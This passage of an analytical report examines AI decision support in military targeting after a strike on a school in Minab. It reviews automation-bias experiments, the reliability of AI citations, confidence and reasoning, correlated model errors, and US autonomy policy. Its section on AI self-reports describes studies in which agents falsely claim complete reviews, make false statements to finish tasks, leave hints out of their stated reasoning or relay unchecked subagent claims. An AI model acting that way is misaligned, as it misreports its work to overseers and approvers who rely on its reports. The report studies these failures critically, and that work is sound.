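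The war-crime finding is less secure. The mission's report isn't binding, and "reasonable grounds" is a much lower standard than a criminal court would require. In *Galić*, negligence alone wasn't enough for a crime, so the finding depends on the mission's statement that the conduct went beyond negligence. Deliberately bypassing a specific warning about this site would support that statement, but an officer who dismissed hundreds of routine alerts at once may never have realised that one concerned a school. The United States could also argue that an accurate missile attack on a chosen building wasn't indiscriminate, even though the choice was a terrible mistake.

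### Efforts to make the Pentagon publish its report

Centcom's commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, ordered the full investigation, which began in March. In May he told Congress that he was committed to transparency. The officials who spoke to Bloomberg said in September that the report had been nearly complete for several months. After the Kabul strike, by contrast, the Pentagon admitted its mistake in less than a month.

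In June senators added a provision to the annual defence bill that would restrict Hegseth's travel money until the department released certain information about its operations (Stassis, 2026, *Senate eyes Hegseth travel cuts without probes into Iran school bombing*). On 13 July lawmakers again called for the Pentagon to release the findings of its investigation into the school strike (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). On 8 October more than 70 Democrats wrote to Hegseth about civilian casualties in Iran. The Republican senator Mike Rounds also told the Associated Press that Congress had received too little information and that he expected a full report.

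Later in October, Bloomberg reported that Hegseth's advisers planned to withhold the report until after the November midterm elections at the earliest. The Straits Times ran the story as *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. A Pentagon official said only that the investigation was ongoing and that there was nothing to announce.

The elections have passed, and as of early December 2026 no release is known. The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) reported that the defence bill was still under negotiation on 17 November. It forecast that Democrats would control both chambers in the next Congress and reported that they had promised closer oversight of the Pentagon.

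The House version of the bill would require the Pentagon to give the House Armed Services Committee the final report within 30 days of completing it. The committee might not publish it. The deadline is weak because the 30 days don't begin until the Pentagon declares the report complete.

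## Experiments on whether people catch a machine's errors

Before the Minab strike, some Centcom staff reportedly expected Maven to flag stale intelligence. One disaster can't show how common such trust is, but researchers can measure it by giving people machine advice that is sometimes wrong and counting how often they follow it. The results vary widely. In one experiment, West Point cadets followed about one in 12 wrong recommendations. In another, members of the public changed their decision about two-thirds of the time when a machine disagreed with them at random.

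The opposite of automation bias is *algorithm aversion*, rejecting a machine's advice even when it is more reliable than one's own judgement. Automation bias could lead an approver to bomb a school because software listed it as a base, and algorithm aversion could lead the same approver to dismiss a correct software warning that the base had become a school.

### West Point cadets and the public

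Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, tested 236 West Point cadets in May 2025. Each cadet judged whether pictured aircraft were friendly or hostile from the shape of the wings, wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, the cadets did ten harder rounds, in which features were partly or wholly hidden and they had only seven or ten seconds to answer. In most of these rounds, they then received advice, supposedly from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomised whether the advice was right.

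*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) had already reported the same experiment on 9,000 adults in nine countries. The new study took 702 people from that group who were 25 or under and had attended university, and the table compares them with the cadets. Apart from the practice scores, the table covers only the easier rounds with AI advice, in which people could see enough to work out the right answer.

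| Measure | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, reported rate | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, adjusted estimate | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Rejected correct AI advice, reported rate | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The reported rates seem to be shares of all the easier rounds with AI advice, including rounds where the advice was right. The adjusted estimates cover only rounds with wrong advice and account for differences in age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI. They are more relevant to an approver, who needs to know how often a mistaken nomination will be approved.

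The figures for rejecting correct advice are probably misleading. If about half the advice was correct, as the design implies, they would mean people rejected nine out of ten correct recommendations. Many cadets must have had the right answer before the AI agreed with them, and Kahn and colleagues appear to have counted keeping that answer as rejecting the advice. They acknowledge that their measure can't fully separate distrust of the AI from confidence in a first answer. Their conclusion that algorithm aversion was much more common than automation bias is therefore weakly supported.

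They also cite the USS Vincennes as a case of algorithm aversion, writing that the Aegis system identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner and the crew rejected that identification. The Navy's investigation doesn't support this. It found that crew members misreported the computer's data rather than knowingly rejecting it.

The difference between cadets and the public in following wrong advice is more convincing, but its cause is unclear. The study attributes the difference to military education and exposure to AI. But once the analysis separated cadets from the public, knowledge and experience of AI did not predict who followed wrong advice. The cadets were also much better at the task. The public scored 52% in practice, close to what guessing between two options would produce, and someone who is guessing has little reason to disagree with a trained adviser. The difference remained after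 the analysis adjusted for practice scores, although five rounds give only a rough measure of skill.

Other differences could matter. The public took the test in 2022, before most people had used an AI chatbot. The cadets were the 45% of those invited who volunteered, and one of the researchers works at West Point. The result is encouraging about these cadets, but it doesn't show that a particular course would make a serving officer equally careful.

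### Does knowing more about AI help?

In the full nine-country sample, Horowitz and Kahn found that reliance on AI rose and then fell with people's background in it, which they scored by combining knowledge, familiarity and experience. People with the lowest scores had a 20% chance of changing their answer after AI advice. The chance peaked at 25% for middling scores and fell to 16% for the highest. They compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it.

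If that pattern holds, a short introduction to AI might make staff rely on it more. However, the survey compared different people and didn't train anyone. Also, only 25 of the 9,016 respondents reached the top of the knowledge scale by answering both questions correctly.

Changing an answer isn't necessarily a mistake. People did so about three percentage points more often in the harder rounds, where they couldn't see enough to check the advice and may have been sensible to take it. People who got every practice aircraft right changed their answers in 18% of rounds with advice, while those who got none right did so in more than 25% of rounds with AI advice. The lower rate could reflect overconfidence, but it could equally be a reasonable response to having done well in practice.

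### Reversing a decision to kill

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports much higher rates of deference in two experiments, one with 135 students in a laboratory and one with 423 US adults online. Participants saw eight aerial images for 0.65 seconds each, half marked with a symbol for enemies and half with a symbol for civilian allies. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant said from memory which symbol it had carried. A robot gave its opinion, and the participant answered again and then chose whether to fire a missile. The researchers showed participants pictures of children and of the damage from a drone strike so that they would take the task seriously.

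The robot introduced itself as fallible, but nobody told the participants that it agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, the students reversed their identification in 58.3% of cases and the online group in 67.3%. Their decisions on whether to kill also contradicted their first identification in 61.9% and 66.7% of cases respectively. In rounds with a disagreement, the students' accuracy dropped from 72% to 54% and the online group's from 65% to 41%, which is below the 50% expected from tossing a coin.

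When the robot agreed, people who kept their answer became about 16 points more confident on a 100-point scale, although its agreement carried no information. An approver who counts a system's agreement as confirmation could make the same mistake.

The robot's appearance mattered little. A talking humanoid persuaded people to reverse their decisions 68% of the time, and a machine that showed its answer only in a text box did so 65% of the time. This makes the result more relevant to military software, which is unlikely to look like a robot.

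The participants had some reason to defer to the robot. The task was hard, they never learned which answers were right, and they couldn't look at the symbols again. The online group also rated the robot as more capable than themselves. Holbrook and colleagues stress that the task doesn't resemble real military procedures. It measures how people respond to a confident machine when they have only a fading memory of the evidence, which is a severe test of an approver's judgement.

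### Missing what the machine doesn't flag

All these experiments concern following wrong advice, which psychologists call an *error of commission*. An *error of omission* is failing to notice a problem because the machine did not flag it. The distinction comes from 1990s research on cockpit automation by the psychologist Linda Skitka and her colleagues.

Skitka's *Automation* describes an experiment in which 80 students carried out simple flight tasks, half of them with a computer that prompted them when something needed attention. Students with the computer missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it failed to flag, while those without it missed an average of 0.18 of the same six. The computer also gave six wrong prompts, and the students using it followed an average of 3.92 of these, although accurate gauges on the same screen contradicted them.

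The computer still helped overall. Students who had it responded correctly to about 89 of 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it, because its many correct prompts outweighed the errors it caused. The same could be true of targeting software, so evidence of automation bias isn't enough to show that people would do better without the software.

The reported reliance on Maven to flag old intelligence would have led to an error of omission. The West Point study couldn't measure such errors because participants could only revise an answer after receiving advice. A cadet who resists wrong recommendations might still fail to ask why the software hadn't mentioned a file's age.

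### What improves checking

Everyone in the aircraft and missile experiments committed to a judgement before seeing the machine's advice, and many still followed bad advice. Judging first might help people resist bad advice, but these experiments can't show how much it helped because they had no comparison group that saw the advice first.

A field study of 62 US military cadets also suggests that people readily change a first judgement. In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) had cadets work with a robot or human adviser for three months, then choose how to trade soldiers' lives against civilians' lives in an imagined war. After the adviser recommended minimising total deaths, 30 of the 62 changed their choice. When the adviser then recommended protecting civilians, 28 of those 30 changed again. The robot and human advisers were about equally persuasive. The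 dilemma had no correct answer. The study also had no comparison group without advice, so some cadets may have changed their choice simply because they were asked again.

How people make the first judgement may matter. Holbrook and colleagues cite an experiment on planning healthy meals in which Buçinca and colleagues reduced overreliance on AI with *cognitive forcing*, meaning steps that make people think analytically. Examples include requiring a period of deliberation before the AI's advice appears, or showing the advice only on request. The method may not work as well for air strikes as for meal plans, but it would be easy to try.

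A first judgement also leaves a record of disagreement, even if the person later abandons it. In the missile experiments, people who reversed their answer had started out about 17 points less confident than people who kept theirs. A headquarters that recorded both answers and the person's confidence in each could send uncertain disagreements for further checking. If it recorded only the final approval, it could not distinguish these cases from ones where the person had agreed with the machine from the start.

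Approvers need access to the raw evidence to check it independently, but access doesn't guarantee that they will. The students in the cockpit experiment had accurate gauges in front of them and still followed about two-thirds of the wrong prompts. A 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that the most effective designs get people to question a machine's output and verify it independently. Explanations that were too simple or too demanding could increase misplaced trust. This suggests asking approvers to report something from the source, such as the date of the latest image and what it shows, not just giving them a link.

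Knowing the machine's error rate should help in principle. Suppose an approver is right 65% of the time, like the online group in the missile experiment, and a machine makes mistakes independently of the approver. If they disagree and the machine is right 80% of the time, the approver's answer has only a 32% chance of being correct:

(0.65 × 0.20) / (0.65 × 0.20 + 0.35 × 0.80) ≈ 0.32

The approver should then defer to the machine, unless there is time to look for more evidence. If the machine is right only 50% of the time, the same calculation gives 65%, and the approver should keep their own judgement. The participants in the missile experiment didn't know which of these situations they were in.

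The aircraft experiments tested a weaker version of this information by describing the adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing. Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as well tested, while the description made almost no difference to the young adults in the comparison group. But the descriptions were unrelated to whether the advice was right, so the cadets' response shows that they paid attention, not that they became more accurate. Telling people that a machine is fallible isn't enough to make them catch its errors either. The cockpit students followed most of their computer's wrong prompts even though they thought its prompts were right only 82% of the time, below the true figure of 94%.

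The evidence on time is less direct. In the aircraft experiments, the harder rounds changed both the time limit and how much of the aircraft people could see, so the published comparison can't isolate the effect of time. In the missile experiments, people could deliberate for as long as they liked but had nothing new to examine. Extra time will probably help most when an approver can use it to open a file or request an image, so simply lengthening the reported 20-second approvals in Gaza might help little unless approvers could also examine more evidence.

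None of these recent experiments added a second human reviewer to check the first one's decision, but they do show that a mistaken human can also sway people. In the nine-country experiment, people changed their answers most often for a well-tested human analyst, and the cadets responded about equally to humans and AI. A second reviewer who gives an opinion first could therefore pass on an error instead of catching it. Another reason for caution is Skitka's view, reported in Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), that people put in less effort when they share a task with other people or with a computer. A second reviewer would probably help more by judging the evidence without seeing the first reviewer's answer.

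Holding people accountable has produced mixed results. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues imposed accountability on professional pilots in simulated flights and found no significant effect on their performance. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* reports two experiments, with students and commercial pilots, in which people who felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more and made fewer errors. Feeling accountable may make people check, or conscientious people may be more likely both to feel accountable and to check. The null result matters more for a headquarters, because it can assign responsibility much more easily than it can make someone feel responsible. Telling approvers that they will answer for mistakes may do little unless they also have the means to find those mistakes.

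### How far the results apply to real targeting

Most participants were students or members of the public. A trained image analyst would know what a military compound looks like and should catch more errors. But experts sometimes accept a trusted machine's errors too. Aviation Today describes a simulator study in which almost all the pilots shut down an engine after a false fire warning, though the researchers had reminded them beforehand of five other signs of an engine fire. Afterwards, the same pilots said the warning alone didn't justify a shutdown. An analyst who has used a system successfully for years might do the same.

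The advice in the experiments was also wrong far more often than a usable military system's should be. The aircraft adviser was wrong about half the time by design, and the robot's opinions were random. People who notice frequent mistakes become suspicious, so approvers using a more accurate system might catch a smaller share of its errors. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, supports this, finding that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. The effect on these experiments may be modest, though, because participants got little or no feedback that would have exposed the bad advice.

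A more accurate system could cause fewer wrong strikes even if people become less vigilant. In a hypothetical example, one system makes 100 mistakes in 1,000 nominations and approvers catch 80, so 20 get through. A better system makes 20 mistakes in 1,000 nominations and approvers catch half, so 10 get through. The share of errors that people catch therefore can't be the only measure of safety.

The lack of real lives at stake could bias the results in either direction. Horowitz and Kahn note earlier research in which people became more cautious about trusting algorithms as the stakes rose. In the missile experiments, people were less willing to reverse an identification of civilians than one of enemies. Fear of killing innocent people might strengthen that reluctance in a real operation. But an approver may also fear that an attacker who escapes will kill friendly troops, which would make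 them more likely to accept a hostile label. Which fear is stronger probably depends on how dangerous it would be to wait.

Real approvers also lack some of the advantages the participants had. They usually see the nomination before forming a view of their own, so its label may influence how they read everything else. They may also face hundreds of nominations, compared with 10 or 12 decisions in the recent experiments, and fatigue and routine would probably make them less careful. If their organisation instructed them to accept the software's recommendations, as it might, they would follow bad advice because the procedure required it, and better individual judgement wouldn't fix that.

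The biggest difference may be in the evidence. In the easier aircraft rounds, anyone who examined the picture properly could tell that the advice was wrong. Approvers could not have found the error in the target folder for Belgrade, or apparently in the one for Minab, so even an approver as resistant to bad advice as the cadets could have approved those strikes.

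## Tests of AI systems that report on their own evidence

The Belgrade target folder did not mention that the target building's location was only an estimate. A language model might have searched beyond the folder and found the embassy's real address. Its summary could have given the approver links to sources, a confidence percentage, an explanation of its reasoning and a list of what it had searched. But these would all have been the model's own reports on its work. Researchers have tested how reliable such reports are, mostly on tasks in web research, mathematics and software rather than intelligence work.

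### Whether cited sources exist and support the claim

*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested 53,090 web addresses that ten AI systems had cited in answers to research questions. The researchers tried to open each address and looked up the dead ones in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. If an address neither worked nor appeared in the archive, they concluded that it had probably never existed. Depending on the system, between 3% and 13% of citations failed both checks. The archive is incomplete, so a few of those pages may have been real.

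The ten systems date from 2025 or earlier, and this problem now has a fairly simple fix. Rao and colleagues gave three models, two of them newer than those ten, a small program that tests web addresses, which cut dead links from 5–16% of citations to under 1%. A smaller model ran the same program but kept proposing addresses the program had already flagged, much as staff reportedly ignored the alerts before the Minab strike. A military system that cites numbered records should be easier to check, because ordinary software can confirm that each record exists.

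An AI system can cite a real source that does not support its claim. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models write research reports and used another model to compare each sentence with the page it cited. For the leading commercial models, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of pages were on the right topic, but the pages supported only 39% to 77% of the claims. Claude Opus 4.5 did best, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 48%.

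More searching made the citations less accurate. When GPT-5.4 could make only two calls to its search tools, 79% of its cited claims had support, compared with 17% when it could make up to 150. For Claude Opus 4.6, the share fell from 80% to 58%.

The method probably exaggerates the problem. It applied a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it, including some that the citation may not have been meant to cover. It also counted uncertain cases as failures, and people reviewed only 50 to 100 of the judging model's verdicts. Even so, a link that opens a report about the right building shouldn't reassure an approver much, because somebody still has to find the passage that supports the claim.

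Summaries can also lose a document's message. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) tested this with documents whose claims either agreed or conflicted with what a model apparently treated as true. It found that a Claude Sonnet model did not faithfully report roughly one in three of the conflicting, official-sounding documents. The model may have been right to distrust some of them. But if a single report describes a supposed command post as a clinic, the approver needs to read that report, even if it later turns out to be wrong.

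### Whether stated confidence matches accuracy

A forecaster is well *calibrated* if about 80% of the claims they call 80% likely turn out to be true. Researchers often score confidence with the Brier score, the average of

(p − y)²

where p is the stated probability and y is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. An answer given with 90% confidence scores 0.01 if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong, so lower scores are better.

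In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues gave 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions, each with four options. A quarter of the questions were practically unknowable, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Someone who guessed at random and always stated 25% confidence would score 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both did better, with 0.103, but five models did worse.

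One human volunteer, with internet access and a minute per question, had a Brier score of 0.105. The volunteer answered 70.5% of the questions correctly, compared with Gemini's 82.7%. Since the Brier score rewards accuracy as well as calibration, the volunteer must have been better than Gemini at telling right answers from wrong ones. But this was only one person, and newer models have since replaced both leaders.

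A newer model overestimated its ability on a much harder task. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to choose 100 unsolved mathematical problems that it had at least an even chance of solving, and to estimate its chance of solving each. After they removed problems that were unclear or already solved, 87 remained. The model's average estimate was 62%, which implies about 54 solutions, but it solved nine.

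The size of that gap won't carry over to targeting, because predicting success on an unsolved problem is different from judging whether a report is true. How the model chose its problems might matter more. Selecting only cases with high estimates tends to select overestimates. A targeting system that shows approvers only the highest-scoring buildings does the same, so its nominations could be less reliable than their scores suggest, even if the scores are accurate on average across all buildings.

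The model's confidence estimates helped to rank the problems. GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra solved four of the 17 that it rated at 75% or higher, and five of the other 70. If this holds for intelligence, a headquarters could use a model's confidence to decide which target nominations to check first, but not which to leave unchecked.

An approver also needs to know what a percentage on the screen measures. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes the confidence a model states in words from the probabilities it computes while producing text. A model can be well calibrated on one and poorly on the other. A test of the computed probabilities is therefore weak evidence about whether the figure is reliable when a summary calls a target "90% certain".

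### Whether the stated reasons produced the answer

Many models now write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. Researchers call the reasoning *faithful* if it reflects what produced the answer. They often test this by adding a hint to the question, such as a remark that points to a wrong option. If the hint changes the answer but does not appear in the written reasoning, the reasoning has left out part of what produced the answer.

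*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues in which reasoning models acknowledged relying on a hint less than 20% of the time. That result is a year old, and it doesn't mean that 80% of all explanations are false. Models can often take the answer to a short question straight from a hint without reasoning. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites later work which found that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to do the task. Comparing dozens of conflicting reports might be such a task, but nobody seems to have published a test of it.

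*Lie to Me* (2026) describes earlier tests in which reasoning models were substantially more faithful than models not trained to reason. But when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it acknowledged that the model was harder to monitor and called the decline serious, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

Staff can test what a model's answer depends on without trusting its explanation. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) proposes that faithful reasoning should contain all the information from the question that affected the answer. Suppose a model identifies a building as a command post, and the target folder includes a note that the commander already believes this. Staff could delete the note and rerun the model several times, because answers can vary by chance. If the model then usually calls the building a house, the original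 answer depended largely on the note, even if the explanation discussed only aerials and vehicles.

### Whether an agent reports truthfully what it did

An AI *agent* is a model that carries out a task in several steps, such as opening files, searching them and writing a report. If an agent reports that it has read every intercept and found no sign of civilians, the finding is worth little unless it did read them all.

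*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, September 2026) tested how accurately AI agents report what they have reviewed. It covered 12 models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents reviewed collections of files, such as a company's software or a set of mathematical proofs, and had to state the scope of their review. All the files would have fitted into each model's working memory. The researchers checked the agents' reports against logs of what they had opened, and counted a file as covered if the agent had seen even one line unique to it.

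| Outcome | Runs | Share of all 1,140 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Covered every file | 366 | 32.1% |
| Missed files and disclosed it | 152 | 13.3% |
| Missed files and didn't mention it | 213 | 18.7% |
| Missed files but claimed a complete review | 409 | 35.9% |

When an agent had missed files, its report was misleading 80% of the time, ranging from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna. Assuming that agents that covered every file reported no gaps, only 37% of the reports that disclosed no gap (366 out of 988) came from agents that had covered every file.

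The researchers had also planted faults in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of the faults, while agents that covered every file missed 32%.

There were only five tasks, and they were deliberately demanding because simpler collections didn't reliably produce the behaviour. The rates therefore don't apply to all work by agents, but reviewing a large body of intelligence may well be closer to these tasks than to easy ones.

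Developers have known about the problem for some time. Smyth and colleagues write that in 2025 OpenAI traced false claims by its o3 model to training that rewarded attempts for looking successful. OpenAI reported reducing these claims by rewarding the model for admitting failure. The GPT-5.6 models, released after that change, still gave misleading reports in 94% of their incomplete reviews. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6, the safety document published with the model, lists "overclaiming success" among the model's misaligned behaviours. Anthropic's cards for its Claude 5 models include scores for false claims of completion. *Claude Opus 4.8 The System Card*, a commentary on an earlier Anthropic card, says that honesty had improved, but an approver can't tell from a general improvement whether a particular review was complete.

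Other reports exaggerate what a real check established. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) classified 235 claims that overstated an agent's success. In 56 of them, the agent had treated an intermediate result or a limited test as proof that the work as a whole had succeeded. In targeting, the equivalent would be confirming that the coordinates match a database and then reporting that the target is verified. The analyst who compared the Belgrade coordinates with a database could also have reported that target as verified.

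An intelligence report may also leave out information for legitimate reasons, such as protecting an informant. *Trilemma* (2026) tested agents in situations where honesty conflicted with confidentiality or with finishing a task. When honesty conflicted with finishing the task, Claude Opus 5 made explicit false claims in 4 of 20 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 2 of 20. Models that anyone can download did so in 41 of 140 runs. A military system should therefore have an approved way to report that it is withholding a source, so that it can protect the source without making a false statement.

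The simplest remedy is to have ordinary software log which files an agent opened and give the approver a list of those it didn't, rather than rely on the agent's account. But the log can't show that the agent understood a file. Agents in the September test failed to report a planted fault 17% of the time even when they had seen all the evidence for it.

### Why a second model may repeat the mistake

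An approver who doubts one model's report might ask another model. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used existing answers to multiple-choice questions to measure how often models make the same mistakes. When two models in a set of 71 both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random choices among the three wrong options would have matched 33% of the time. In a larger set of 349 models, where most questions had ten options, the models' wrong answers matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choices.

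Models from the same company shared more errors. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies, which makes it harder to use the two best models to check each other. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade others, it overrated those less accurate than itself because it marked wrong answers as correct whenever it would have made the same mistake.

*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found that 37 models all failed the same 160 questions out of about 12,000, and that all 37 gave the same wrong answer to one of them.

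Newer results suggest that the problem persists. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, an October 2026 test of 15 models, found that those that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. This doesn't show that agreement has risen from 60%, because the subject is different and the measure may be too. If 87% means the share choosing the most popular wrong answer, two randomly chosen failing models would agree about 77% of the time. A majority vote of the 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, less than the best single model's 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, so when the majority was wrong, it had usually outvoted a model with the correct answer.

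Adding models can still help if people choose them well. *SciTrue* (2026) reports that the three strongest models combined scored 72.2 on a test of checking scientific claims, compared with 69.9 for GPT-5.5 alone. Combining all eight models available at the time lowered the score to 66.2.

When the question is only whether a building is a command post, two models that are both wrong always agree, because there is only one wrong answer. An approver therefore needs to know how often the second model is wrong when the first one is. None of the figures above quite measures that, and no public test does so for targeting.

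Even two models with completely different weaknesses can make the same error if they read the same file, and Palantir's re-checking tool would have the same limit if it searches only the target's own file. Agents that delegate work to other agents add another risk. In a system card quoted by Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic acknowledges that Claude Opus 5 "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them".

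### A command post with three citations

In this invented case, a model reports with 90% confidence that a two-storey building is an enemy command post, and cites three items from different dates and offices. All three exist, and each supports the sentence that cites it. The report would therefore pass both citation tests described above.

| Cited item | What the model's summary includes | What the approver must open | What it reveals |
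|---|---|---|---|
| Intercept report, 3 March | A commander is working from the building | The full transcript and its serial number | The speaker said only "the house by the bakery", and an analyst picked this building |
| Allied agency's assessment, 6 March | The building is a command post | The assessment's source list | Its only source is the 3 March intercept, under the same serial number |
| Drone image, 8 March | Aerials on the roof and four parked vehicles | The image and the request sent to the image analyst | The request asked the analyst to look for a command post at this address |

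The first two citations come from the same intercepted phone call. A reader could not have told this from the summary, because the allied agency had rewritten the intercept in its own words, dated it three days later and put its own name on it. A second model that received only the three summaries would probably have counted three sources too.

Suppose there was a 10% chance that the building was a command post before any of this evidence arrived. The intercept is six times as likely if the building is a command post as if it is not, and the image is twice as likely. If the approver counts the allied assessment as separate evidence of the same strength as the intercept, the odds are 1/9 × 6 × 6 × 2 = 8, or a probability of 89%, which is close to the model's stated confidence. Without the duplicate, the probability is 57%. If most large houses nearby also have aerials and several cars, the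 image adds nothing and the probability falls to 40%. The vague reference to a bakery could lower it further.

Checking the serial numbers might take an analyst ten minutes, or software a few seconds if agencies record them consistently. The approver may not have permission to read the transcript, and an ally may not share its source list. In either case, someone with access should trace the sources and tell the approver how many original observations there are. If nobody can find out, the cautious course is to treat the allied assessment as a copy.

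### No public error rate for targeting

Published tests rarely use military intelligence, and none of the figures above measures how often a model misidentifies a target. Multiplying them would not give a valid overall error rate, because they come from different models doing different tasks. Armed forces may have better figures that the public can't examine.

In *Testing the Limits*, Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, and Dorsey argue that the tests AI companies use to decide whether a model is safe enough to sell don't cover international law or military decision support, including systems that help select and prioritise targets. They want tests of the entire system, including the data, the screens, the operators, the chain of command and the pace of work. A model that reports uncertainty well in a laboratory may be little help to an officer who has only seconds to read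 each report.

One of the few military figures available comes from the Pentagon, which has said that an AI assistant cut the time needed to validate information about civilians by 97% in an Army exercise. Nobody has independently verified that claim, and Shoker and Dorsey point out that faster validation isn't necessarily accurate. If the assistant did in two minutes what used to take more than an hour, evaluators should first check how many schools it missed.

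Civilian tests could understate or overstate the reliability of AI reports in targeting. An AI system should invent fewer citations when it uses a closed database of numbered records than when it searches the open web. However, an enemy may plant false reports or stage activity for a drone to film, and the research questions in these tests didn't involve anyone trying to cause a strike on the wrong building.

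### A fair comparison with human analysts

People misreport evidence too. The CIA gave the wrong address for its target in Belgrade, and a sailor on the Vincennes misreported the airliner's altitude. If a model makes fewer mistakes than the people who would otherwise do the work, refusing to use it could lead to more deaths. Critics sometimes instead compare AI systems with an ideal analyst who reads everything and never exaggerates.

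That objection is serious, but the public evidence can't settle it. The volunteer in *ConfidenceBench* wasn't an intelligence analyst, and there seems to be no public error rate for analysts who identify targets.

A fair test would give the same files and the same deadline to analysts working alone, to a model working alone, and to analysts using the model. The files would need known answers and hidden faults, such as a duplicated intercept, an old database entry or a single report that mentions a clinic. Famous cases like Belgrade wouldn't work, because models have probably learned the outcomes from their training data. Examiners would count the civilian buildings wrongly confirmed and the real targets missed, and check whether each report disclosed what its author hadn't read.

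Tests should count mistakes per day as well as per nomination. Suppose analysts working alone produce 50 nominations a day and get 4% wrong, while analysts with a model produce 1,000 and get 2% wrong. The model has halved the error rate, but wrong nominations have risen from two a day to 20. Whether that is an improvement depends partly on whether the extra 950 nominations were needed.

The test should also measure whether copies of a system tend to make the same mistakes. Ten analysts may misread a file in different ways, which gives a reviewer some chance of noticing the disagreement. If every headquarters uses the same model, they could all make the same mistake on the same day, and their agreement would look like confirmation to a reviewer.

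## The 2026 disputes over who must approve: the Pentagon, Anthropic and the Geneva talks

In 2026, governments, companies and diplomats argued mainly about whether a person must make the final decision to attack, and much less about what that person should check first. The rules they debated therefore offer little guidance on how far an approver should trust an AI system's report.

### Directive 3000.09 and software that only recommends

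The main US policy on autonomy in weapons is the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version. It requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be designed to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't define "appropriate", and Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the Pentagon for keeping the phrase from the 2012 version without clarifying it.

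In a 2018 paper, the US government said that the right level of human judgment varies with the weapon, the kind of warfare and even between functions of the same weapon. That is reasonable, because a ship's crew facing a missile can't deliberate as long as a headquarters planning a strike on a warehouse. But a standard this flexible sets no minimum for the headquarters. US allies use similar language. According to The Cove, an Australian Army website, Britain requires "appropriate human oversight", and NATO's principles refer to "appropriate levels of judgment and care". None of these phrases settles whether an approver must look at the original intelligence.

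How much scrutiny a system receives depends on its category. An *autonomous weapon system*, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A *semi-autonomous weapon system* is meant to engage only targets that an operator has selected, although its software may find and identify possible targets. The examples in the table are illustrative.

| System | Example | Senior approval |
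|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapon used to attack | A drone that finds and strikes vehicles by itself | Three senior officials before development and three before fielding |
| Supervised autonomous weapon that defends a base, ship or vehicle against objects | A ship's gun that shoots down missiles | Not required |
| Semi-autonomous weapon | A homing missile fired at a chosen target | Not required |
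| Software that isn't a weapon system | Possibly a program that recommends targets | The directive doesn't apply |

A decision-support system such as Maven could belong in either of the last two rows. The directive excludes systems "that are not weapon systems" and leaves the definition of a weapon system to the Pentagon's dictionary. There is a good argument for excluding software that proposes targets but launches nothing. If lawyers instead treated it as part of the weapon it serves, it would probably count as semi-autonomous, because a person selects each target, even if they look at it only briefly. It would then need testing and understandable controls, but no senior approval.

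The closest the directive comes to a rule on evidence is its requirement that the relevant staff be able to understand and audit data sources. For Maven, this might mean displaying the date of a database entry. But the directive is mainly meant to prevent weapons from hitting something their operators didn't intend to hit. At Minab, the missiles struck the building that staff had chosen, so the weapons arguably worked as designed.

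*Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes treating the software-driven kill chain as a weapon system itself. That would bring targeting software under the directive, but the software would still not need senior review unless the Pentagon also changed the exemption for semi-autonomous systems. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, prefers to update the existing definitions.

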